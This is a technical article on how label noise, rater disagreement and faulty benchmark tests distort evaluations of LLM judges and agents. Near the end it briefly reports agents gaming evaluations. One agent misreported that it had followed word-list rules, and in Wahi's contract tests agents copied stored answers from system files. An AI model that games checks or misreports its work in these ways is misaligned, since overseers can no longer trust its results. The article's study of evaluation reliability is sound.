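Overall, the judge looks as good as people, but it does worse than they do on the unanimous items and appears to beat them easily on the disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the disputed items create an illusion of overall equality. They saw the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large 2. These models are old, and the researchers didn't tune the prompts for each one, so the scores are weak evidence about current judges, but the effect of disputed items on the comparison doesn't depend on the model.

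A judge's lead over people on disputed items is not evidence of skill, because a coin toss can produce the same lead. Suppose two physicians each pass or fail 100 answers and disagree about 60 of them, so they agree 40% of the time. A coin toss matches each physician about 50% of the time, so it seems to beat them. On the 60 disputed answers, the physicians never agree, by definition, while the coin always matches one of them. The coin's weakness shows only on the other 40 answers, where the physicians always agree and the coin matches them about half the time. Elangovan and colleagues demonstrated this effect with simulated ratings and a random labeller.

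The same objection applies to the unanimous items. People score 1.00 on them because the researchers selected items on which those people agreed, and a sixth person would not match every label. A fairer test leaves out one of the five people at random and keeps the items on which the other four agree. Based on the published shares, that is about 63% of the MNLI items, which is the 58% with full agreement plus a fifth of the 25% with one dissenter. The person left out agrees with the other four on 92% of these items (58/63), and the judge agrees with them on about 88%. The gap is thus about four percentage points, compared with 11 when people get a perfect score by construction.

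On SNLI, a similar dataset, the same calculation gives 91% for the fifth person and 80% for the judge. So the judge is in fact much worse than the fifth person on clear SNLI items, but most of its apparent deficit on clear MNLI items comes from how the groups were formed.

With ratings on a scale, a judge can also agree less with experts on items where the experts agree with each other. In SummEval, three experts rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. For coherence, Mistral Large 2 had an alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median rating over the whole set. Its alpha was 0.55 on the 21% of summaries where all three experts gave different ratings, but only 0.35 on the 12% where all three gave the same rating.

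Its Spearman correlation, which depends only on order, rose instead, from 0.56 overall to 0.62 on the unanimous summaries. The judge ranked these summaries well, but its scores did not match the experts'. It never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

Splitting the data can leave very small groups. In MT-Bench's comparisons between the chatbots Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, people were unanimous on just 26 items. GPT-4 agreed with them on 85% of these, but its alpha was −0.05 because people preferred GPT-3.5 in 24 of the 26.

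Using a single rater as the reference can also change which judge scores higher. Elangovan and colleagues examined relevance ratings for the summaries on which the experts disagreed most. Against the experts' median, Mistral had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 and Sonnet 0.36. Against one expert, Mistral had 0.19 and Sonnet 0.22. With only about 300 summaries in the group, neither lead is much larger than sampling error, but both correlations were substantially lower against the single expert.

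### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

For questions of taste, there may be no correct label to recover from the ratings. Elangovan and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that compares the spread of human ratings with the spread of the judge's. They call it binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it works as follows:

1. Group the items by their median human rating.
2. Within each group, pool all the human ratings and calculate the share of 1s, 2s and so on. Do the same for the judge's ratings, preferably from repeated runs.
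3. Measure the distance between the two distributions.
4. Average the distances, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the items.

If P is the human distribution, Q the judge's and M the average of the two, the distance is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no rating in common.

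Suppose that, for a group of medical answers with a median rating of 8, half the physicians' ratings are 8, a quarter are 7 and a quarter are 9. A judge that gives every answer an 8 matches the median every time, but its ratings are at a distance of 0.31 from the physicians'. The distance would be 0 if the judge reproduced the physicians' mix of 7s, 8s and 9s.

For Mistral's coherence ratings, the distance was 0.36 over all summaries, 0.30 where the three experts all gave different ratings and 0.69 where they all agreed. This is consistent with the judge's tendency to give middling scores, which resemble the spread of human ratings when the experts disagree but often miss their shared rating when they agree.

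The measure rewards a judge for reproducing human variation, whatever its cause. If some of the physicians' 7s are slips, a judge gets credit for making slips at the same rate. A judge can also get a perfect result by giving 7s, 8s and 9s in the right proportions within a group, even if it gives them to different answers than the physicians did. Elangovan and colleagues mention a related weakness. If every human rater gives an item a 1 and the judge gives it a 4, pooling the figures may hide the error. They recommend reporting agreement by level of human certainty alongside the new measure.

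### Asking for every reasonable rating

Even several ratings per item don't show when a single physician finds more than one score defensible. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* identifies two causes: ambiguity, when a task lacks the context needed to work out what a speaker meant, and vagueness, when it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

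Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared two ways of collecting ratings. *Forced choice* requires a rater to pick one option. *Response-set* rating asks her to mark every option that she considers reasonable. In an earlier version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues set out how the two are related:

forced choices = F × E × θ.

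Here θ gives, for each possible set of options, the share of raters who would judge exactly those options reasonable after careful thought. The matrix E gives the chance that a lapse of attention turns one set into another. F gives the chance that a rater who must pick only one option picks each of the options in her set. The model assumes that E and F are the same for all raters, but they may vary between items.

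Forced choices do not contain enough information to recover θ. Suppose physicians have to say whether a medical answer is safe to send, and 60% say yes. It may be that 60% think only "yes" is reasonable and 40% think only "no" is. Or all of them may find both verdicts reasonable, and 60% happen to choose "yes". The forced choices are identical, but "no" is acceptable to 40% of the physicians in the first case and to all of them in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters have no lapses of attention, θ is recoverable from forced choices only if the form has a separate option for every possible set of reasonable verdicts. A form with "yes", "no" and "both are reasonable" would meet this condition.

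The loss of information does the most harm when people and judges settle doubtful cases differently. Suppose 60 of 100 medical answers are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and the other 40 could reasonably be called either. The physicians cautiously call all 40 unsafe. Judge A calls them all safe, while Judge B calls them all unsafe but gets some of the 60 clear answers wrong.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
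|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the 60 clear answers | 60 | 45 |
| Same verdict as the physicians on the 40 borderline answers | 0 | 40 |
| Measured agreement | 60% | 85% |
| Verdicts that no physician would find reasonable | 0 | 15 |

An ordinary agreement study would choose Judge B, which makes all the indefensible errors.

To avoid this, Guerdan and colleagues also ask the judge for response sets. For each item and option, they calculate the share of people who include the option and the chance that the judge does, then average the squared differences. Under this measure, the judge's score does not improve when it matches one person's arbitrary choice on a borderline item.

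In their published study of 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice validation could select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. That is the largest loss they report, so it doesn't show how much worse the selected judge usually is. It also counts as a loss only if response sets are the right standard. A company that wants its judge to copy the physicians' caution on borderline answers has a reason to prefer the way Judge B rates those answers, and should then write the rule into the rating instructions.

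In the earlier version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues used an existing dataset of online comments in which one category combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". They varied the assumed share of people in that category who would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable label. With a share of 20% or less, the usual agreement measure picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best of the five judges for filtering comments. With a share of 30%, it still picked Sonnet, even though Sonnet matched the filtering decisions implied by the full set of labels each person would accept on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small matched them on 84%. Nobody had asked the original raters which other labels they found reasonable, so the example shows that the measure can pick the wrong judge, but not how large the error is in that dataset.

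Guerdan and colleagues also simulated different rating budgets in that version. Going from one to three human ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. Decisions based on one rating differed from those of the whole simulated population on 30% of items. When the form included an option for doubtful cases, one rating per item led to judges as good as those chosen with three ratings on a form without it. Random rating errors affected the ranking of judges less than differences in how people and judges resolved borderline items, because all the judges were compared with the same human labels, errors included.

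Another approach is to remove the ambiguity before anyone grades the outputs. For *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 business scenarios and planted three ambiguities in each. In one scenario, a company had to achieve "broad market adoption" for a new product, with no definition of success. Management experts answered clarifying questions, and the researchers used the answers to write partly and fully resolved versions of each task.

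Before this, three experts had tried to identify the type of decision and the planted ambiguities in 15 of the tasks. Their pairwise agreement was 82.2%, with a kappa of 0.731, so people can agree fairly well about why a question has no single right answer.

The AI's advice scored higher once the ambiguities were resolved, especially on adherence to constraints. Some of that gain may come from clearer grading, because an evaluator cannot easily tell whether advice meets an undefined constraint. For another criterion, Ozturk Birim and colleagues asked the evaluator to take the view of an experienced executive and score how far it agreed with the recommendation. Some of the difficulty remains there even after the ambiguities are resolved, because two executives who know all the facts may still disagree.

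### The ceiling that noisy labels put on a correlation

Where a true score does exist, noise in the labels limits how closely any judge can match them. Write each label as the true score T plus noise, and each judge score as the judge's stable assessment J plus noise. If the two kinds of noise are independent of each other and of the items, they leave the covariance unchanged:

cov(judge, label) = cov(J, T).

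They do increase the variances. Since reliability is the share of variance that is not noise,

var(judge) = var(J) / reliability of the judge,

var(label) = var(T) / reliability of the labels.

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Substituting these expressions gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the labels),

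where true r is the correlation between J and T. Charles Spearman published this result, known as attenuation, in 1904.

Suppose the true quality of the medical answers has a variance of 4, and the noise in one physician's ratings also has a variance of 4. One rating then has a reliability of 0.5. Averaging several ratings reduces the noise and raises the highest correlation a judge can reach with them. The table shows the correlations for two judges, one perfect and one whose correlation with true quality is 0.65. Each judge gives an answer the same score on every run.

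| Physicians averaged | Reliability of the label | Perfect judge | Judge with a true r of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

One physician's ratings correlate at 0.71 with true quality, compared with 0.65 for the imperfect judge, so the physician is the better rater. But the judge seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Its scores correlate at 0.56 with the average of three physicians' ratings, while two physicians' ratings correlate at only 0.50 because both contain noise.

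The mistake is to compare the judge with an average of raters while comparing people with individual raters. The judge scores 0.46 when compared with one physician at a time, which correctly places it behind the physicians. The overall MNLI figures have the same flaw, because the 0.70 for people comes from individual labels while the judge's 0.72 comes from comparing two majorities. A tester can avoid this by comparing the judge with each rater separately, or by comparing both the judge and one left-out rater with the average of the others.

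The formula counts errors that all the physicians share as true quality. These errors raise the measured reliability, and a judge that makes the same errors gets a higher correlation. The formula also treats every difference between physicians as noise, even when they differ because they read the instructions in different but reasonable ways. In that case, a large panel gives a stable average, but the average may not match any physician's view.

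### An occupational audit with very noisy averages

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) audited 33 judge configurations against workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a nine-point scale, on which 7 meant a response was just good enough to use without edits. The test set contained 4,501 of the full dataset's 45,796 ratings. Each response had only one rating, so the researchers could not measure how much workers would agree on the same response.

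They could estimate the reliability of an occupation's average rating. They divided the workers in each occupation into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages across occupations, repeating this 200 times. The median correlation was 0.049. Half the ratings give a noisier average than all of them, so Lyu and Thompson applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of the full set:

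reliability = 2 × 0.049 / (1 + 0.049) = 0.093.

By the attenuation formula, even a perfect judge would then correlate at about √0.093, or 0.30, with the workers' averages.

The ceiling changes how to interpret an actual judge's correlations. The researchers had fine-tuned a version of Qwen3.5-9B on workers' ratings. They tested it by having it score each response separately, and also by showing it some examples and then having it score all the responses to a task together.

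| Averages compared | Reliability of workers' averages | Approximate ceiling | Responses scored separately | Responses scored together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By task | 0.065 | 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.096 |
| By occupation | 0.093 | 0.30 | 0.254 | 0.087 |

The correlation of 0.254 is low in absolute terms but close to the ceiling of 0.30. Dividing the correlation by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of about 0.83, which suggests that the judge tracks occupational differences well.

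That corrected figure is far too uncertain to rely on. The interval for the correlation between half-samples runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which corresponds to ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40. The corrected correlation could then be anything from 0.64 to 1.8, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The calculation also covers only 237 of the 307 occupations in the main analysis, because the others had too few different raters to split.

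The two halves of an occupation contain different tasks as well as different workers, so the low reliability does not mean that workers disagree about the quality of a given response. An occupation with varied tasks will have unstable averages even if all its workers use the same standards. The estimated reliability was 0.731 for broad job families, which pool many more ratings. Lyu and Thompson therefore treat 0.30 as a rough guide that depends on the assumptions of the classical model, not as a limit on every correlation between judges and workers.

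Some of their findings do not depend on this estimate. Scoring responses together raised the judge's rank correlation with individual ratings from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with occupational averages fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Both ways of scoring were tested against the same noisy labels, so a low ceiling can't explain the fall. The fall recurred in a separate set of tasks and workers, for which the researchers had fixed the success criteria in advance.

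Label noise also doesn't explain large differences in average score, because independent errors that average zero weaken a correlation but do not shift the mean. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses 3.23 points below the workers on average and found 3.0% of them acceptable, while the workers accepted 61.1%. A Llama-3.3-70B judge, whose ratings barely varied, accepted 97.9%. Claude was much harsher than the workers and Llama much more lenient, but the ratings don't show whether the workers' standard is right.

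The audit does not establish how well the judges score single responses. The best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, even after Lyu and Thompson calibrated them against workers' labels. This could be close to the best possible result if most of that variance is noise, but it is a bad result if workers would mostly agree about a given response. Second ratings for even a few hundred responses would help to distinguish these cases.

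### A narrow range at the top of the scale

A correlation, like a reliability coefficient, depends on how much the items differ in quality. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with true quality over a broad mixture of medical answers. Scale the scores so that their variance is 1. True quality then explains 0.8², or 0.64, and the other 0.36 is the judge's error. Now test the judge only on good answers, whose quality has 0.3 times the original spread. The variance due to quality shrinks to 0.64 × 0.3², or 0.058, while the error stays at 0.36. The new correlation is

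√(0.058 / (0.058 + 0.36)) ≈ 0.37.

The judge's errors are the same size as before. If quality follows a bell curve, its spread among the best tenth of the answers is about 0.41 times the full spread, and the correlation falls to 0.48. Among the best hundredth, the spread is about 0.31 times the full spread, and the correlation is 0.38. Noise in the physicians' ratings would lower these correlations further.

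A low correlation among the best answers is therefore weak evidence that the judge makes larger errors on them, although it does mean that the judge can't order them well. To find out whether the errors are larger, a tester should compare their size in points across the range of scores.

The managerial study shows how such a narrow range can arise. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had one model, the best of four at detecting ambiguities, answer all 90 versions of their tasks. Separate human evaluators scored some of the answers to validate the automatic scores. Answers from one strong model probably vary less in quality than answers from a mixed group, especially once the ambiguities are removed. If most of the answers score near the maximum, the automatic and human scores can have nearly the same average but hardly correlate.

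Splitting items by human agreement also changes the range of ratings. In SummEval, Elangovan and colleagues found that experts agreed more about summaries with a median rating of 1 or 5 than about those in between. This is partly arithmetic, because three ratings have a median of 5 only if at least two of them are 5, whereas ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have a median of 3 with no two the same. Unanimous items therefore tend to include more extreme ratings, and the wider spread may account for some of the rise in Mistral's rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.62.

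### Why extreme labels are often too extreme

Noise affects the labels at the ends of the scale in a particular way. An answer with a rating of 9 may deserve it, or it may be a 7 that met a generous physician. If the average answer deserves a 5, there are many more 7s than 9s available to be overrated. The 9s therefore contain more lucky answers than unlucky ones, and their true scores are lower on average. With bell-shaped quality and noise, the expected true score is

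mean + reliability × (label − mean).

With a mean of 5 and a reliability of 0.6, an answer labelled 9 has an expected true score of 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.4. A judge that correctly gives such answers 7.4 on average will appear 1.6 points too harsh. Likewise, answers labelled 1 have an expected true score of 2.6, so an accurate judge will appear 1.6 points too lenient. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

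Averaging more ratings reduces the effect. The average of three independent ratings would have a reliability of 0.82, and an answer with an average of 9 would have an expected true score of about 8.3. A tester can also check for the effect directly by taking the answers that one physician rated 9 and averaging another physician's ratings of them. If that average is also 7.4, the judge scores these answers no lower than a second physician does.

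If the tester instead picks the answers that the judge rated 9, the sample over-represents answers that the judge scored too high by chance, so the judge seems too generous. Anyone who groups items by one noisy rating will find the other rating less extreme.

Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain why Mistral almost never gives a 5 in SummEval. The experts' alpha for coherence was 0.55. If that is roughly the reliability of one expert, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.79. When all three rated a summary 5, its expected true score is then only about a fifth of the way from 5 to the mean, which is a small correction on a five-point scale.

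The formula is least exact at the ends of the scale. A physician can underrate an answer that deserves a 10 but cannot overrate it, so her errors there do not average zero. In the occupational data, 49.7% of the ratings used for training were 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale, so a bell curve describes the ratings poorly.

A model can be right to predict cautious ratings for uncertain items and still give a wrong count of the good ones. Lyu and Thompson fitted a statistical model that predicted a worker's rating from the words in the response. Its average prediction was only 0.05 points below the workers' average, but 43.5% of its predictions reached 7, compared with 61.1% of the workers' ratings. A model that predicts the expected rating pulls uncertain cases towards the middle, so fewer of them score above a pass mark. The same problem remained after they calibrated the judges' scores to match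 workers' average ratings. The errors in the mean almost disappeared, but the estimated share of acceptable responses was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points.

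## Audits of outcome labels: when the recorded success or failure is wrong

A long task usually has only one recorded outcome, with no second rating to expose a mistake. Somebody has to check what the agent did during the run to find out whether the recorded outcome is correct.

An audit can reveal a *false failure*, where the agent completed the task but was labeled as failing, or a *false success*, where the agent failed but was labeled as succeeding.

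### A perfect evaluator checked against imperfect labels

Suppose the medical assistant files 1,000 referrals and gets half of them right. The script checks the hospital database and mistakenly records 10% of the correct referrals as failures and 5% of the incorrect ones as successes, which makes 50 false failures and 25 false successes. An evaluator that is right about every referral will disagree with the script on all 75. The tester will see 92.5% agreement and wrongly count 50 false positives and 25 false negatives against the evaluator.

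The apparent errors depend on how often the assistant succeeds, even if the script's error rates stay the same.

| Referrals truly correct | Agreement | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 90.5% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 99.4% | 51.4% | 0.51 |

When 90% of the referrals are correct, 90 of the 185 recorded failures are actually correct referrals, so the perfect evaluator seems to pass almost half of the bad ones. A tester who tracked the assistant from the second row to the third would probably conclude that the evaluator had become too lenient.

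### Recorded successes of web agents

AgentRewardBench, which researchers use to test judges, contains 1,302 runs in which AI agents attempted tasks on websites, with expert verdicts on whether they succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had one expert re-check 30 of the recorded successes. The expert rejected 8 of them, or 27%.

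Rosset and colleagues drew the 30 runs at random from the successes that ended within the step limit and that they considered high quality. They did not pick runs on which a judge disagreed with the label, so 27% is a fair estimate for that pool, although with 30 runs the 95% interval is about 14% to 44%. The estimate doesn't cover the other successes or false failures.

They call the 27% a false positive rate, which usually means the share of truly failed runs that were recorded as successes. Here it means the share of recorded successes that are wrong, which can be much larger. If 300 of 1,000 runs were recorded as successes and 80 of those had actually failed, 27% of the recorded successes would be wrong. If every recorded failure was correct, 780 runs failed in total, and the usual false positive rate would be 80 out of 780, or about 10%.

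Some of the eight may also depend on interpretation. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was "a desktop screenshot", and it chose one with a phone screenshot. The original annotator may have missed this or accepted any screenshot. Rosset and colleagues count a run as a success if a reasonable user would consider the task done. They would accept an agent rounding $5.95 to $6, but not buying a warranty nobody had asked for. A second expert with a different rule might have rejected more or fewer of the 30.

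In a separate study, Rosset and colleagues had two people independently judge each of 106 web runs, then showed them the verdict and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, a judge the researchers had built. The annotators then changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. One annotator described a search for a weekly house cleaner. The agent had selected a "weekly" filter on one site but recommended a provider it had found elsewhere, with no evidence that this provider offered weekly cleaning.

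That correction looks sound and suggests that people checking long runs tend to miss failures near the end. But, like the people in Zheng and colleagues' study who saw GPT-4's judgments, the annotators were no longer independent of the judge.

Many web benchmarks use a judge to record whether a run succeeded. The judge supplied with the WebVoyager benchmark gave a success rate of 74.6% to Fara-7B, a small agent model, and 90.6% to GPT-5. The Universal Verifier gave them 37.9% and 71.0%, which roughly doubles the gap between the two agents. Its figures are probably too low, since in Rosset and colleagues' tests it rejected almost a third of the runs that people had called successful. However, it very rarely passed runs that people had called failures, so the higher figures could be right only if most of the runs that WebVoyager's judge accepted and the Universal Verifier rejected were the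 Universal Verifier's mistakes.

### Recorded failures in command-line tasks

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 5,723 tasks for training agents that work in a computer's command line. Tests written by a language model decided whether the agent had completed each task. To check the recorded failures, the researchers drew 300 failed runs at random and gave four language models the instructions and full transcript of each. By majority vote, the models judged that the agent had completed the task in 67.7% of these runs (95% interval 62.2% to 72.8%).

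A high rate of false failures is plausible given how the tests were built. Another model checked that each set of tests ran without errors and that every test failed before the agent had done anything. These checks catch tests that pass too easily, but not tests that reject correct work.

Still, 67.7% is the rate at which four models disagreed with the tests, and no person checked whether the models or the tests were right. The models read transcripts, in which an agent may wrongly report success, while the tests examined the actual files. Cheng and colleagues describe such a case from another benchmark. An agent had to fix a document's layout by swapping words for synonyms from a list. It used words that were not on the list, saw that the layout warnings had gone, and reported that it had followed the rules. A judge that relied on the transcript would change a correct failure label to a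 success. The four models agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.742), but they all read the same transcripts, so the same false report could have misled all of them.

If the models are right, the result undermines another of the study's findings. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 39.8% of the Terminal-World tasks and 79.8% of those in a rival collection, so Cheng and colleagues concluded that their own tasks were much harder. Counting 67.7% of the failures as successes would raise the 39.8% to about 81%. The rival collection may have false failures too, so its tasks could still be easier, but the pass rates alone would not be evidence of that. Cheng and colleagues use the re-judging only to explain why training an agent to avoid its failed runs made it worse.

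### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes all the tests without seeing them. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is an audit of 138 of these problems. They are the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

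- In 49, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed at once.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One problem came from a code change that had fixed three faults, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

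The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500 would be faulty, so the rate for the full set is at least 16.4%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. The two may define a faulty problem differently, but the audit suggests that the earlier estimate was too low.

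The choice of problems also determined which faults the engineers could find. A test that accepts wrong fixes makes a problem easier, so o3 would probably have solved that problem consistently, and it would not have been among the 138. The audit therefore provides good evidence of false failures but very little evidence about false successes.

Even on a faulty problem, some recorded failures will be correct because the submitted fix was bad anyway. To find the error rate among recorded failures, someone would have to review the submitted fixes.

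Failures can also come from the machine that runs the tests. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its systems, for example because a test needs internet access. Other systems had recorded at least one success on 11 of the 16.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July it reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline searched the tasks and the models' failed attempts for signs of faults, and five engineers independently reviewed each task it flagged. The pipeline counted 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). In one broken task, The Decoder reported, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks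 to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

Models can still pass many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public set had reached 80.3%, but the engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the set. Some of these may have had tests that were too easy, because The Decoder mentions tests that let incomplete solutions through.

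A model can also pass an unfair test from memory. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning correctly identified roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Its solution passed the tests, but the recorded success is poor evidence that a model could solve the problem from the description alone.

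### Labels that depend on scripts and models

A benchmark that grades mostly by program may still leave part of the decision to a judge. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, describe one example, τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. A run must pass every check that applies to its task. In the retail tasks, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For 40 of the 114 retail tasks, GPT-4.1 also reads the conversation and decides whether the agent met certain requirements. If the database is correct on these tasks, the judge's verdict can determine whether the run succeeded.

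Requiring every check to pass protects against false successes but makes false failures more common. If three checks each independently reject 4% of correct runs, the combined label will be wrong for 11.5% of correct runs. The text checks can cause both kinds of error. For some airline tasks, a program searches the agent's messages for a required piece of information, such as an amount. This check will pass an agent that gives the right amount and later replaces it with a wrong one, and it may fail an agent that writes the right amount in a different format.

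Bouchard and Chauhan point out that the judge comes from the same model family as the simulated customer and one of the agents they tested. Using the retail labels to test a judge based on GPT-4.1 would therefore mean comparing it partly with itself on those 40 tasks.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their labels more carefully when they built *AJ-Bench*, a test for judges that can use tools to inspect an agent's work. It includes 104 runs on office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use whose scripts compare the agent's finished file with a stored one. Because such scripts cannot cover every acceptable result, they inspected all 104 runs by hand instead of relying on the recorded outcomes. They also removed tasks with subjective instructions or unstable screens. This should make the labels more accurate, but a judge that does well on the remaining tasks may do worse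 on the kind they removed.

Shi and colleagues labeled some web searches by a majority vote of six models. Versions of two of these models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the judges under test. They used this method for only 27 of the benchmark's 516 runs, so it can't have affected the overall results much.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a code-quality benchmark in which a model labeled 39 of the 54 directories of code. Senior engineers scored the other 15 on a five-point scale and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi tuned the model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, then used it to label the rest.

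The model's error on the 39 directories is probably larger than 0.3 points, because Wahi measured that figure on the same 15 directories used to tune it. The judge under test went through similar tuning. It matched 80% of the labels on the 15 directories but only 51.9% on all 54, which implies that it matched about 12 of the 15 human labels and 16 of the 39 model labels. Wahi attributes the drop to a prompt that fitted the tuning examples too closely. That probably explains part of it, but the labels for the 39 directories came from the model instead of a human, so errors in those labels may also have contributed.

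Software can also change human labels after people have given them. Wahi used contract clauses that professional reviewers had marked as acceptable or not. The program that loaded their decisions marked a clause as acceptable whenever its record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer had written the opposite in a comment. An AI agent lost credit for correctly flagging that one contract lacked required tax clauses, and an automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

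Another faulty label in Wahi's tests helped expose cheating. In a set of 47 contract cases, one stored answer required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Several runs scored 47 out of 47, which no honest analysis could achieve. The agents had copied the stored answers from files on the system. Without access to those files, the same set-up scored 68.1%.

### Re-deciding only the disputed cases

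Checking every run by hand takes a lot of work, so testers usually ask experts to re-decide only the cases where the evaluator and the label disagree. This corrects some labels but leaves a bias in the evaluator's favour.

Suppose again that half of the 1,000 referrals are correct and 75 have wrong labels. Evaluator A is right every time. Evaluator B repeats 45 of the wrong labels and also misjudges 40 referrals whose labels are right, so its true accuracy is 91.5%. B disagrees with the labels on 70 referrals. B is wrong on 40 of these, and the label is wrong on the other 30. Experts then reopen all 70 and decide each one correctly.

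They find that 30 of the 70 disputed labels were wrong, or 43%, although the error rate for all 1,000 labels is 7.5%. Wrong labels are much more common among disputed cases than elsewhere, so a sample picked for disagreement cannot give the overall rate. That also requires the error rate among the 930 cases where B and the label agree:

overall error rate = (share disputed × error rate among disputed) + (share agreed × error rate among agreed)

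= (0.07 × 0.43) + (0.93 × 0.048) ≈ 0.075.

Dividing the 30 corrected labels by 1,000 gives 3%, which is too low because it leaves out the 45 mistakes that B and the labels share, which the experts never see.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with the original labels | Agreement after experts re-decide B's disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 100% | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| Evaluator B | 91.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% |

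The review moves B's score further from the truth. If experts review only the pass-or-fail labels that an evaluator disagrees with, and they decide correctly, the evaluator's score can't fall. Each label they overturn changes an apparent error into a correct verdict, and cases where the evaluator made the same mistake as the label still count as correct.

Evaluator A is perfect but scores lower than B both before and after the review. Also reviewing the labels A disputes would fix this, because A disagrees with every remaining wrong label. In practice no evaluator is perfect, and several may make the same mistake.

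A better procedure is to have experts also re-check a random sample of the agreed cases, without telling them either verdict. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain about 10 wrong labels, which suggests that B and the labels share roughly 45 mistakes (95% interval about 25 to 83). Re-checking only the disputed cases would find none of these shared mistakes.

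## Estimating a judge's error from a small labelled sample that may itself be wrong

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can correct its average score without knowing which verdicts were wrong. The tester estimates the judge's error rates from a *calibration sample*, a small set of outputs that have both the judge's verdict and a trusted label, then uses those rates to adjust the judge's average score on a much larger unlabelled set.

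Many researchers use automated judges without comparing them with people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed papers on whether language models' confidence predicts their mistakes. Of the 61 papers that used automated judges, only 14 compared the judges with people.

### Correcting a raw pass rate

Suppose the medical judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 70% of 1,000 answers. If a share θ of the answers is good, its expected pass rate, by the formula from Collot and colleagues, is

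p = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2 + 0.7θ.

This judge would pass 55% of the answers if half of them were good, and 83% if 90% were. Its false positives and false negatives cancel out only when two thirds of the answers are good. The raw pass rate overestimates the share of good answers when that share is below two thirds, and underestimates it when the share is above. Judging more answers does not remove this bias.

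Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the medical judge, this is (0.70 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71.4%. The change is small because 70% is close to the point where the errors cancel. A pass rate of 30% would become 14%, and one of 15% would become −7%. A negative result comes from chance or a wrong error rate, and testers usually replace it with zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate.

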